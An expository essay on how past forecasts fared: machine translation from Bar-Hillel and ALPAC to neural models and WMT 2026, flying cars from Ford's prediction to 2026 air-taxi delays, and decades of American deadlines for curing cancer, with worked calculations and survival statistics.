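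Bar-Hillel correctly predicted that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not come "in the foreseeable future". He also made the stronger claim that no "imaginable program" could interpret the pen sentence. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that machine quality "will never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. This extended a sound argument about the methods of his day to all future methods.

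### What ALPAC measured

In October 1963 the American agencies paying for the research asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice. In April 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC reported its results in *Language and Machines* (1966).

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, ran its main experiment. He took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book and had 36 people, half of whom knew Russian, rate sentences on a nine-point scale of intelligibility. Among the raters without Russian, the human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". In a separate reading test on physics papers, readers of raw machine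 translations worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

In sample translations of an article on space biology, one system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

The committee also calculated whether raw output could save money. It was cheaper to produce, but each reader lost time. With the committee's figures, the saving in dollars per thousand Russian words was

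21.60 − 7.63 − 0.80*N*

where *N* is here the number of readers, 21.60 is the price of a cheap human translation, 7.63 the cost of machine output, and 0.80 the value of the extra time each reader spends. The saving disappears at the eighteenth reader, and one agency routinely made 175 copies. Having people correct the output first, which translators call post-editing, made it dearer than hiring outside translators from the start.

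ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". Its members saw no urgent need for it either, since about 500 translators were registered for work in Washington. They recommended funding research on language as a science and practical aids such as specialised glossaries. They also quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who correctly believed that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would acquire the necessary knowledge.

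According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the committee's findings left machine translation without substantial American funding for about twenty years. He notes, though, that several projects had closed before 1966, that Georgetown's funding had stopped in 1963, and that a group in Texas carried on until 1975. He also says that the committee's $20 million estimate of government spending included work on other subjects, and that the true figure was probably $12–13 million. He faults the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and officials, but thinks its scepticism about translation quality was justified.

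### Learning from translations

The method that eventually worked began at IBM in the late 1980s, among researchers who had come from speech recognition. Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and their colleagues used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. They had a computer estimate from millions of words how the two languages correspond, instead of writing grammar rules themselves.

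Suppose one pair of phrases is *chien noir* and "black dog", and another is *chien blanc* and "white dog". From the first pair alone, *chien* could mean either "black" or "dog". Only "dog" appears in both pairs, so the program raises the probability that *chien* means "dog", which makes it more likely that *noir* means "black". Repeating this over a large collection of pairs produces a dictionary with probabilities attached, without anyone having to write it.

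To translate a French sentence *f*, the program looks for the English sentence *e* with the largest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The first term is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, which the program estimates from counts of short word sequences. The second is the probability that someone would translate *e* into French as *f*. Multiplying the two favours sentences that are both good English and faithful to the French. This is essentially Weaver's code-breaking idea. Bar-Hillel had devoted part of the survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) to criticising the "overestimation of statistics". In 1988 an anonymous reviewer rejected an early IBM paper, saying that everyone had recognised Weaver's approach as mistaken by 1950.

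Later versions translated short phrases instead of single words, and in 2006 Google put a statistical system online. The results were rough but often usable. Because these systems processed only a few words at a time, they would still tend to translate the "pen" holding John's toy box as a writing pen, the more common meaning.

Neural networks removed much of that restriction. A neural translation system represents each word as a long list of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the network so that its output comes closer to human translations of the same sentences. In 2014 researchers added a mechanism called attention, which lets the network give different weights to the words of the source sentence as it produces each word of the translation. Google switched to neural translation in 2016. The next year Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published the transformer,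 a network built almost entirely from attention, and tested it mainly on translation. A transformer computes the representation of "pen" from all the surrounding words and their order, so it can treat the two inkstand sentences differently.

Large language models are transformers trained to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, most of which isn't translated. They can translate on request and take a whole document into account. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system in which a language model writes and refines several translations of each passage, then language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best.

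Dostert's promise was fulfilled 47 years late, counting from 1959 to Google's first statistical system, if rough but useful text is enough. If the text has to read well, the delay was at least 57 years.

### Was Bar-Hillel wrong?

Bar-Hillel was right that the pen sentence requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that no machine could have it. He had considered only having people write the facts down. Language models acquire much of this knowledge as a by-product of predicting text, because people rarely write about a toy box being inside a writing pen. Nobody has to list the sizes of things, and a model can answer questions about the eight chairs without having stored each answer.

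Bar-Hillel's example is famous, so a model may have been trained on discussions of it. Sets of similar puzzles are better evidence. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a translator working into French has to decide what "it" refers to, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reviewed such puzzles in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) and reported that language models were solving about 90% of them. They doubted that this amounted to common sense in general. Translation mainly requires the right word, though, and the models were already finding it in most of the cases that Bar-Hillel considered hopeless.

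His estimate of the difficulty was also good. He had warned that if practical translation required machines with general knowledge, it would have to wait for the solution of a problem many orders of magnitude harder than building aids for translators. Translation of the quality he had in mind largely did have to wait for that solution.

### From parity to harder tests

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their neural system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. They meant that raters' scores for the system and for professional translators did not differ statistically significantly. The raters judged sentences one at a time.

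Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as judges. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the judges showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations. When they saw whole documents, they clearly preferred the human versions, because they could now notice when a name or term changed from one sentence to the next. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On text first written in Chinese, the human translators did better. The parity claim was therefore true of the test Microsoft had used, but not of translation as most people would understand it.

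The main public comparison of machine translation systems is the yearly evaluation at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). By 2025 the systems did so well on ordinary passages that the organisers picked difficult ones and subtitled their findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The 2026 round covered 23 translation directions. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) provides one of its rankings, using a language model as the judge. Large general-purpose models ranked near the top and small open models near the bottom. Human translations written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. Machine translations corrected by a person had an average rank of 1.3 and came first or second in every language pair in which they were included. Bar-Hillel had recommended this combination of machine translation and human correction in 1960, but machine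 output was then too poor to be worth correcting.

The low rank of the unaided human translators calls for some caution. It may mean that polished work beats a first draft, or that the judging model penalises translations that depart from the structure of the original. Human judges can have a similar bias. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), untrained raters tended to mark down freer human translations and favour literal machine ones. Still, Carroll's raters in 1966 put every human translation well above every machine translation, and the judge's preferences could affect the ranking now only because that gap has closed.

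Literary text is harder for machines to translate. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), Bar-Hillel thought that a novel's translator should know the author's background, have some creative ability, and preferably have lived among speakers of the original language. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024), Ran Zhang and colleagues tested language models on published fiction. Professional translators strongly preferred the human versions, and the models' translations were more literal and less varied. Much stronger models have appeared since.

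Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little written text for a system to learn from. Google Translate covered about 240 of them in 2024. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, uses a well-known test set for translation from English into 55 languages and dialects. Giving a model a grammar book is a promising alternative to training it on large amounts of text. Kalamang, for example, has fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model, given a Kalamang grammar and word list, translated into the language about as well as a person who had studied the same material. That person was a beginner, but earlier methods would have needed far more text than exists in Kalamang.

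### Why it worked in the end

Machine translations were useful long before they were good. Hutchins notes that Georgetown had working systems at an American nuclear laboratory and a European one by the time ALPAC criticised its output, and from 1977 Canada used a specialised program to translate weather forecasts. A reader can often use a translation that is two-thirds right, whereas a fusion reactor that returns two-thirds of the energy it absorbs produces no electricity to sell. Under ALPAC's formula, machine translation already came out ahead by $13.17 per thousand words when a document had only one reader. The web later created huge numbers of such readers, most of whom would never have hired a translator. By 2016 Google Translate handled more than 100 billion words a day.

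Researchers also gained a quick way to check whether a change had helped. Carroll's experiment took more than 160 hours of rating to compare six translations. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences in a machine's output also occur in human translations of the same text. It is crude and can give a good translation a low score for using different words, but a computer calculates it in seconds, so a team could try many versions of a system in a day. BLEU and some of its successors have become less useful as systems have improved. Cohere's researchers now use a language model to judge translations, because they found that two newer automatic measures no longer track human ratings well.

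The text and computers that machine translation relied on came mostly from people with other aims. Canada's parliament published in two languages for its citizens, and companies developed graphics chips, later used to train neural networks, largely for video games. The 1954 experiment had about nine kilobytes of fast memory available. More money for translation research in 1966 would not have produced the web or a modern processor. Eurotra, a large rule-based project that the European Community funded through the 1980s, gives some evidence of what it would have bought. The project ended in 1992 without an operational system.

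## Flying cars

A flying car, in the original sense, is a vehicle that its owner can drive on the road and fly. An American engineer had a working one in 1949, and the government later approved it for sale, but hardly anyone bought it. The main promise has since shifted to electric air taxis, which take off vertically and can't drive on roads.

### From Ford to Uber

In 1940 Henry Ford predicted, without giving a date, that "a combination airplane and motorcar is coming", and added, "You may smile, but it will come." The Mental Floss article *Henry Ford's Attempt to Make Us All Pilots* finds his confidence mystifying, because he had already tried and failed to sell ordinary people a small aeroplane, the Flivver. His test pilot had died flying a Flivver in 1928.

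The combination of car and airplane came within a decade, when Molt Taylor, an engineer in Washington state, flew his Aerocar in 1949. It was a small car with detachable wings and a tail, which the driver could fold up and tow as a trailer. The US aviation regulator certified it in 1956. A Texas manufacturer offered to mass-produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found only about half that many, and built six in all. According to Samson Sky's *Henry Ford's Vision of a Flying Car Future* (2016), the Ford Motor Company took an interest in 1970 but never put the Aerocar into production.

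Paul Moller, a Canadian-born engineer in California, spent decades developing the Skycar, a four-seater designed to take off vertically on ducted fans and fly at more than 300 miles per hour. He took deposits and repeatedly announced that deliveries were a few years away. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued him and his company, accusing them of misleading investors. It noted that some forty years of development had produced a prototype that could hover about fifteen feet above the ground. Moller settled and paid $50,000, and no customer ever received a Skycar.

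Uber proposed a service instead of a private vehicle. Uber Elevate's *Fast-Forwarding to a Future of On-Demand Urban Air Transportation* (2016) opens with a trip from San Francisco's Marina to San Jose that takes 15 minutes instead of nearly two hours. The aircraft would be electric and fly at up to 150 mph for 100 miles at a time, IBTimes UK reported in *Uber Elevate aims to offer on-demand, electric flying car service within a decade*. Uber also claimed that using them would eventually cost less than using a car. Sage (2016), in *Uber sees flying commuters in 10 years*, put the start of commuting by air at "less than 10 years from now", which meant before October 2026. In 2017 Uber promised demonstration flights by 2020, and soon afterwards it set 2023 as the date for commercial service. It met neither date, and in December 2020 it handed the project to Joby Aviation, a Californian aircraft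 maker.

### The power needed to hover

A hovering aircraft stays up by pushing air down. Suppose its rotors sweep a total area *A* and draw air of density *ρ* through at speed *v*. The mass of air passing each second is *ρAv*. In the ideal case this air ends up moving at 2*v*, so the upward force, or thrust, is

*T* = *ρAv* × 2*v* = 2*ρAv*²

The power needed is the thrust multiplied by the speed of the air at the rotor, *Tv*. Solving the first equation for *v* and substituting gives

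*P* = *T*¹·⁵ / √(2*ρA*)

A vehicle of two tonnes weighs 19,620 newtons, and air at sea level has a density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. With these fixed, the designer can choose only the rotor area. Real rotors waste some power, so the table includes a figure for rotors that are 75% efficient.

| Total rotor area | Ideal power | Power at 75% efficiency | Speed of the air below |
|---|---|---|---|
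| 80 m² (a light helicopter) | 196 kW | 262 kW | 72 km/h |
| 40 m² (an air taxi with six large rotors) | 278 kW | 370 kW | 102 km/h |
| 4 m² (fans that fit on a car) | 878 kW | 1,170 kW | 322 km/h |

A family car needs about 20 kilowatts at motorway speed. A car-sized vehicle that hovers on small fans needs more than fifty times as much, and pushes air at the ground as fast as the winds of a Category 5 hurricane. Ducts around the fans can cut the ideal power by up to about 30%, but it remains far above a helicopter's. Lighter materials and better motors also help, but the formula still applies, so a vehicle small enough for a parking space is poorly shaped for hovering.

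### Batteries against petrol

Electric motors are light, simple and easy to spread over several rotors, so an aircraft can survive the loss of one. But batteries store far less energy than petrol for their weight. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours, and a kilogram of aircraft battery pack holds about 250. An electric motor turns about 90% of its energy into motion and a petrol engine only about a quarter, which narrows the gap from 48-fold to about 13-fold.

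A 2,000-kilogram flying car with a 600-kilogram battery would store 150 kilowatt-hours, of which 135 would reach the rotors. That is enough to hover for 22 minutes with 40 square metres of rotor, or for seven minutes with 4 square metres. About 45 kilograms of petrol, a full tank in an ordinary car, would deliver as much useful energy.

Wings greatly extend the range, because a winged aircraft in forward flight needs thrust equal to only about a tenth of its weight. At 240 km/h and with typical propeller losses, the same battery would carry the vehicle about 200 kilometres. Two minutes of hovering and a 20-minute emergency reserve reduce this to roughly 100. The EH216-S, a pilotless two-seater from the Chinese company EHang, has sixteen rotors and no wings, and its range is about 30 kilometres, according to *活力中国调研行* (2026), a report by the Anhui news outlet 大皖新闻.

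Batteries can power flights across a city but not long trips. Joby flew a prototype more than 150 miles on a single charge in 2021 and flew one faster than 200 mph the following year. Uber's figures for range and speed were reasonable engineering forecasts.

### Noise, pilots and places to land

Engineers have made progress on noise. Large rotors can turn slowly, and slow blade tips are much quieter. NASA measured 45 decibels when Joby's aircraft flew over at about 500 metres, which is less than the usual background noise of a city. But people who live beside a landing site would hear it from much closer, and many times a day.

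Learning to fly takes longer than learning to drive. An American private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flight training and usually takes more. Private flying in the United States still has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. At 150 mph, that is between six and seven per 100 million miles, five or six times the rate for cars. Automation could remove the need for piloting skill, and EHang's aircraft already carries no pilot, but if the computer fails in flight, the aircraft can't stop at the side of the road as a car can.

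Air traffic control would also need rebuilding. American controllers handle about 5,000 aircraft at the busiest moments. If one in a thousand of the country's roughly 280 million road vehicles were in the air, there would be 280,000 aircraft to handle. Software could probably keep that many aircraft apart, but somebody would have to prove it safe and get every operator to use it.

Getting to and from landing sites limits how much time a passenger saves. On Uber's San Jose trip, a passenger who spends 40 minutes reaching one landing site, boarding, and travelling on from the other still arrives an hour earlier than by car, but with the same 40 minutes would arrive later on a trip that takes 30 minutes to drive. Most American car trips are under ten miles, so air taxis would save little or no time on most of them. More landing sites would help, but they need land and the consent of neighbours.

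The fare is another obstacle. By the figures above, a 100-kilometre flight uses about 90 kilowatt-hours, four or five times what an electric car uses, but at 15 cents each they cost only about $13. The aircraft, the pilot, maintenance, replacement batteries, landing fees and insurance cost far more. Uber argued that a feedback loop would lower fares, and Robotics 24/7 reprinted the argument in *Uber Looks to Future On-Demand Transportation with Air Vertical Takeoff & Landing*. More users would keep each aircraft busier and fill more of its seats, which would lower prices. Lower prices would attract more users, and larger orders would make the aircraft cheaper to build. The loop is plausible once it has started, but the service has to attract enough passengers at its first fares, before any of those savings exist.

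### Did regulation stop the flying car?

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, thinks that people rather than physics stopped the flying car. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) he argues that the necessary machines were within reach by the 1930s. One of his favourite examples is the autogyro, an aircraft whose unpowered rotor lets it land in a very small space. In 1936 a pilot landed one in a Washington park and drove it through the streets to the Department of Commerce.

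Hall then looks at American energy use per person, which grew for generations but levelled off in the 1970s. He finds that technologies needing little energy, such as computers, largely arrived as science fiction writers had predicted, while those needing a lot did not. He blames a culture in which people came to see energy use as a vice, along with regulators, lawsuits, and research funding that protected established ideas. Without these, he thinks, engineers would have gone on improving private aircraft and many people would now own one.

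The history of light aircraft gives Hall good evidence. American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Lawsuits over accidents, some involving planes decades old, had made insurance so expensive that Cessna stopped building piston aircraft in 1986. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna started again. But total deliveries recovered only to about 3,000 a year by 2007. Fear of lawsuits was therefore only part of the problem, though Hall could reasonably reply that the lost years had done permanent damage.

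Hall's explanation fits the Aerocar badly. The regulator approved it well before the wave of lawsuits and the levelling-off in energy use, and Taylor still couldn't find 500 customers. Hall could point out that approval took seven years. Light aviation was also tiny at its peak. In 1978 Americans bought more than ten million new cars, several hundred for every light aircraft. Since 1982, the rules have let Americans fly very light single-seaters without a licence or a certified design, and people use them mostly for fun. But the same rules forbid flying over towns, so they can't show what a lightly regulated commuter aircraft would have achieved.

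Hall's emphasis on energy is harder to defend. Free electricity would take only a few dollars off the fare in the example above, and would not make the battery lighter. Regulation seems to have made small aircraft more expensive and slower to improve. But an unregulated flying car would still have needed a wide rotor or a runway, and its owner would have had to learn to fly it.

### Air taxis in late 2026

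Joby and Archer, another Californian company, both went public in 2021 with plans to carry paying passengers in 2024. In mid-2026, Joby was still promising commercial flights that year, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*. By November, both companies had moved their first American passenger flights to 2027. Ryan (2026) explains in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* that neither has a type certificate, the US regulator's approval of an aircraft design. Joby expects the regulator's pilots to train on its aircraft in the first half of 2027, before beginning the flight tests that count towards certification.

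Joby's other early market is Dubai. The city has approved landing sites at the marina and near the international airport, so the ground facilities for the first route are ready. *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service* (Browning, 2026) gives 2027 as the target there too, if the aircraft is certified by then.

Archer is further behind. Its piloted Midnight prototype circled Hawthorne Airport in Los Angeles around the start of December, as AIN reported in *Archer’s Midnight eVTOL Prototype Makes First Flight in Los Angeles* (2026). But Archer's permit for these demonstrations covers only ordinary runway flights. When Ryan wrote in November, no pilot had yet taken a Midnight from vertical flight to flight on its wings, the manoeuvre an air taxi depends on.

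EHang is the closest to offering a public service, and the obstacles it faces are now mostly regulatory. It holds Chinese approvals for the EH216-S's design, production and airworthiness, and its joint venture in the city of Hefei has a certificate to operate the aircraft. The EH216-S flies a fixed sightseeing loop over a park there, and 大皖新闻 found in August that its passengers were invited customers and journalists. An EHang executive put the total in Hefei at more than 5,000 flights (闫, 2026, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*).

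EHang still lacked permission to sell tickets to the public. In late June a piloted light aircraft, unrelated to EHang, had a serious accident in China, and regulators grew more cautious about the whole industry. EHang then withdrew its 2026 revenue forecast, according to *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) in China's National Business Daily. Its chief executive insisted that neither demand nor technology was at fault. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* describes "an indefinite regulatory stall at home". Hall could fairly cite this delay in support of his argument, although sightseeing flights don't show whether commuters would pay to fly to work.

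Two German companies ran out of money before their aircraft entered passenger service. Lilium had raised more than $1 billion for a jet with about thirty small ducted fans, a design that needs a great deal of power to hover. It filed for insolvency in late 2024, after the German parliament's budget committee refused to back a loan, and a rescue attempt failed early the next year. Volocopter had promised to carry passengers at the 2024 Paris Olympics but made only demonstration flights without them. It filed for insolvency that December, and an Austrian aircraft maker later bought its remaining assets.

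### What counts as a flying car

Mental Floss concludes that, seven decades after Ford's prediction, there was "still no sign" of the flying car. The Aerocar had by then existed for about sixty years. Both judgements are defensible, because Ford predicted a machine and most of his readers probably imagined one in every garage. The verdict changes with the goal:

| Goal | Verdict in December 2026 |
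|---|---|
| A combined aeroplane and car exists | Met by 1949 |
| Paying passengers fly between landing sites in a city | Met by 1953, by helicopter |
| An electric aircraft can fly 100 miles, and can reach 150 mph | Met by 2022, in separate flights |
| Commuters use such aircraft on demand by October 2026 | Missed |
| Flying this way costs less than driving | Not met; Uber set no date |
| Ordinary households fly where they used to drive | Not met |

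The helicopter service in the table was New York Airways, which carried passengers between Manhattan and the city's airports and for some years flew from the roof of a skyscraper. It relied on federal subsidies until 1965. An accident on the roof killed five people in 1977, and the company went bankrupt two years later. If Joby opens in Dubai in 2027, its aircraft will be quieter and probably cheaper to run than those helicopters, but its service will be far more like New York Airways than like the Aerocar.

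Changing the goal can be reasonable. Someone who wanted a flying car only to avoid traffic may be happy with an air taxi, just as the mill owner was happy with electric motors instead of a forty-year belt. It becomes misleading when a promoter raises money for a flying car that people can keep in their garage and later counts a few airport routes as success, or when a critic adds a new condition each time one is met. Neither problem much affects Ford's forecast, because it gives no price, date or number of buyers, but that also made it of little use to anyone deciding whether to build a road. Uber's forecast included a speed, a range and a deadline, so a city planner could have used it but would have been misled.

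## Cures for cancer

Cancer is more than a hundred diseases in which cells multiply and spread when they should not. Since 1969, campaigners and officials in the United States have set at least four deadlines for conquering cancer or halving the death rate from it. They missed the three that have passed. But doctors can now cure or control several cancers that used to kill most patients, and the American death rate from cancer has fallen by a third since 1991.

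### Four deadlines

*Mr. Nixon* (1969) was an advertisement that the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer placed in the Washington Post that December, less than five months after the first Moon landing. Its headline was "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." The committee asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" and hoped that by then, July 1976, cancer would be as rare as polio. It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, as saying, "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber thought the country lacked only the will and the kind of money and planning that had gone into the Moon programme.

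Farber had some grounds for hope. In 1948 he had reported the first drug-induced remissions in children with leukaemia, though they were temporary. By 1969, according to the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and bring temporary remission in 17 more.

President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million for cancer research in January 1971, and signed the National Cancer Act that December. The act gave the National Cancer Institute (NCI) more money and independence but set no date for a cure. Expectations were high anyway. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *War On Cancer* quotes a Dr. Letton, who called the legislation "the greatest thing ever done by the United States". Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, objected that an all-out search for a cure would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's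 laws of gravity. The cancer death rate was still rising in July 1976.

In the mid-1980s the NCI set a measurable goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000. Peter Greenwald, who ran its prevention division, said its goals for 2000 were "achievable, if the country is willing to make the effort" (*DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA*, The Cancer Letter, 1986). Trends in the American Cancer Society's yearly report, *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), imply that the rate fell by only about 5% between the early 1980s and 2000.

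The NCI's next goal was much bolder. *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (The Cancer Letter, 2003) reports that in February 2003 the institute's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, told his advisory board that he wanted "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015". It also reports his argument that "exponential" growth of knowledge made the goal possible. He thought doctors could reach it without curing every cancer, by preventing some and controlling others for life. But knowledge of a disease can grow faster than its treatments improve. Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015, about 40,000 more than in 2003, though the population had also grown and aged.

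The White House's *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It* (2022) set the current goal of cutting the cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years, or by 2047. At the launch, President Biden said, "I promise you, we can do this" (LAist, 2022). Halving the rate in 25 years requires a steady fall of 2.7% a year, but it has been falling by about 1.5%. At that pace, it would be 31% lower by 2047 and would not halve until around 2068.

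### One name, many diseases

Smallpox, diphtheria and polio, the diseases in the 1969 advertisement, are each caused by one kind of microbe that is foreign to the body, whereas a cancer grows from the patient's own cells. It starts when mutations in a few genes, called driver mutations, make a cell divide when it should not or stop it from dying when it should. A typical tumour has four or five. In 2018 Matthew Bailey and colleagues compared more than 9,000 tumours of 33 types and identified 299 genes with such mutations. Two people with lung cancer may have different driver mutations, and a drug that targets one person's may not help the other.

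Even within one patient's tumour, the cells differ genetically. In 2012 Marco Gerlinger and colleagues sampled several parts of individual kidney tumours and found that about two-thirds of the mutations were missing from at least one part. Some of these differences can make cells resistant to treatment. Suppose one cell division in ten million produces a mutation that protects a cell from a certain drug. A one-gram tumour contains about a billion cells, which took about a billion divisions to produce, so the mutation has happened about a hundred times before the patient takes the first dose. The drug kills nearly all of the tumour, and a scan may show nothing left. But if the resistant cells double once a month, the tumour will grow back to its original size in less than two years.

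Two drugs together can work far better than one. If no single mutation protects against both, the chance that this tumour already contains a cell resistant to both is less than one in a thousand. But some mutations protect against several drugs at once, and patients can tolerate only a limited amount of treatment. A cancer that has spread may also contain a thousand times as many cells as this one, which makes double resistance quite likely.

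Lung cancers with a mutated EGFR gene typically evolve resistance to treatment. The drug gefitinib shrinks most of these tumors, but they typically start growing again after about ten months, in about half of cases because of one particular further mutation. Chemists then designed osimertinib to work despite that mutation. It roughly doubled the time before tumors grew again, but other mutations can make them resistant to it too. Bacteria and viruses evolve resistance in much the same way.

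Cancer cells are also hard to poison selectively because they are so similar to healthy ones. Penicillin does people little harm because it stops bacteria from building cell walls, which human cells don't have. Most older cancer drugs attack dividing cells, including healthy ones in the bone marrow, the gut and the roots of the hair. Doctors often have to stop at a dose that both the patient and some of the cancer can survive. David Mann, a physician who wrote to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1986, described the problem as the failure to discover a "cancercillin".

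### Cancers that doctors can now cure or control

The table gives five-year relative survival figures from Siegel and colleagues. Relative survival compares patients' survival with that of similar people in the general population, so a figure of 100% would mean that the cancer caused no extra deaths within five years.

| Cancer | Diagnosed in the mid-1970s | Diagnosed 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia in children under 15 | 50% | 89% |
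| Testicular cancer | 83% | 95% |
| Chronic myeloid leukaemia | 22% | 70% |
| Brain and nervous system | 23% | 33% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 3% | 13% |

These figures understate the progress against childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer, because treatment for both was already improving by the mid-1970s. In the early 1960s, fewer than one in ten children with the most common type of leukaemia survived for five years. Before the drug cisplatin, doctors could cure perhaps one in ten men whose testicular cancer had spread widely, and they now cure about eight in ten.

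Nearly every case of chronic myeloid leukaemia is driven by the same genetic fault. Two chromosomes swap pieces, creating a gene whose protein keeps the cell dividing. Researchers in Philadelphia noticed the abnormal chromosome in 1960, and in 2001 American regulators approved imatinib, a pill that blocks the protein. That year, Brian Druker and colleagues reported an early trial in which blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on adequate doses. Most patients now have a near-normal life expectancy, though many have to keep taking a drug. Imatinib works much less well in the late stage of the disease, when the cells have more mutations.

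Testicular cancer became curable partly by luck. In 1965 Barnett Rosenberg, a biophysicist studying electric fields, reported that bacteria near his electrodes had stopped dividing. Platinum dissolving from the electrodes was the cause, and the discovery led to the drug cisplatin. In 1974 Lawrence Einhorn began combining cisplatin with two older drugs, and tumours disappeared in most of his patients because testicular cancer cells die unusually readily when a drug damages their DNA. Most of these tumours also release proteins into the blood, so doctors could tell within weeks whether a treatment was working.

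Doctors made progress against childhood leukaemia by combining drugs they already had and treating the brain separately, because most of those drugs did not reach it. For decades they enrolled a large share of their patients in trials and compared one treatment schedule with the next. Blood and bone marrow samples quickly showed whether the treatment was working. However, the treatment does lasting damage. Siegel and colleagues cite a study in which nearly one in six survivors of childhood cancer had a major heart or circulatory problem by the age of 50, compared with fewer than 1% of other people.

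A cancer can be hard to treat even when mutations in the same gene drive most cases. Most pancreatic cancers have a mutation in KRAS, but chemists spent decades looking for a drug that would attach to the KRAS protein, and regulators approved the first one only in 2021, for lung cancer. Pancreatic cancer has also usually spread by the time doctors find it.

### Counting survivors and counting deaths

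Five-year survival can rise without anyone living longer. Suppose a cancer kills every patient at 70, whatever their doctors do. If patients are diagnosed at 67, after going to a doctor with symptoms, they all die three years later, and five-year survival is zero. If a new scan finds all the tumours at 64, the patients still die at 70, but that is six years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 100%. This misleading effect of earlier diagnosis is called lead-time bias.

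Screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. If the 100 patients go to a doctor at 67 as before, but a scan finds harmless tumours in another 100 people, five-year survival rises from zero to 50%, although the number of deaths is again the same.

Survival rates can change for reasons other than treatment. Five-year survival in prostate cancer rose from 68% in the mid-1970s to 97% in the mid-1990s, as a blood test came into wide use and found many tumours that caused no symptoms. Survival in pancreatic cancer has risen partly because scans now pick up more tumours of a milder type, and for the common type it is only 8%. Survival can also fall while treatment improves. In cancer of the body of the womb, it fell from 84% to 81% over two decades as the aggressive types grew from 9% to 21% of cases. Survival improved for patients with the aggressive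 types and stayed about the same for those with the common type.

Death rates avoid these errors, because a death counts once whenever the diagnosis came. They need adjusting for age, since cancer mostly kills older people and a country with more of them will have more cancer deaths. Statisticians calculate the death rate in each age group, and then average these rates using the age groups' shares of a fixed reference population:

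adjusted rate = sum over age groups of (share of reference population × deaths / people in the group)

The rise in American cancer deaths is much smaller after adjusting for population growth and aging. *Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986) reports that between 1962 and 1982 the number of deaths rose by 56%, deaths per 100,000 people rose by 25%, and the age-adjusted death rate rose by 8.7%.

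### "A qualified failure"

John Bailar, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Elaine Smith, at the University of Iowa, judged the whole effort against cancer by the age-adjusted death rate, which had risen by about 8% since 1950. Without lung cancer, it had fallen by 13%. But deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had been falling for reasons that had little to do with better treatment, and without those two as well, the rate had changed by less than 1%. Bailar and Smith concluded that 35 years of work on treatment "must be judged a qualified failure" and recommended moving research money towards prevention. They also thought the NCI had no realistic hope of halving the rate by 2000.

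Their critics replied mainly that the data were too old. Vincent DeVita, the NCI's director, and David Korn of Stanford pointed out that many people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed and treated between 1972 and 1975, before doctors had published some of the best results. According to The Cancer Letter, James Holland, a pioneer of chemotherapy, told reporters that many cures already existed but "just haven't come out of the computer yet". Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, objected that one overall figure hid opposite trends. Between 1950 and 1980 the death rate had fallen by 31% among people in their early thirties and risen by 21% among people in their late sixties.

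Bailar and Smith answered that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis, with breast cancer the main exception, so any major improvement by 1981 should have been visible in the figures for 1983. Among the young, the death rate fell 31%, but it was already low, so this meant only about 8 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, while the rise among people in their late sixties meant 125 more.

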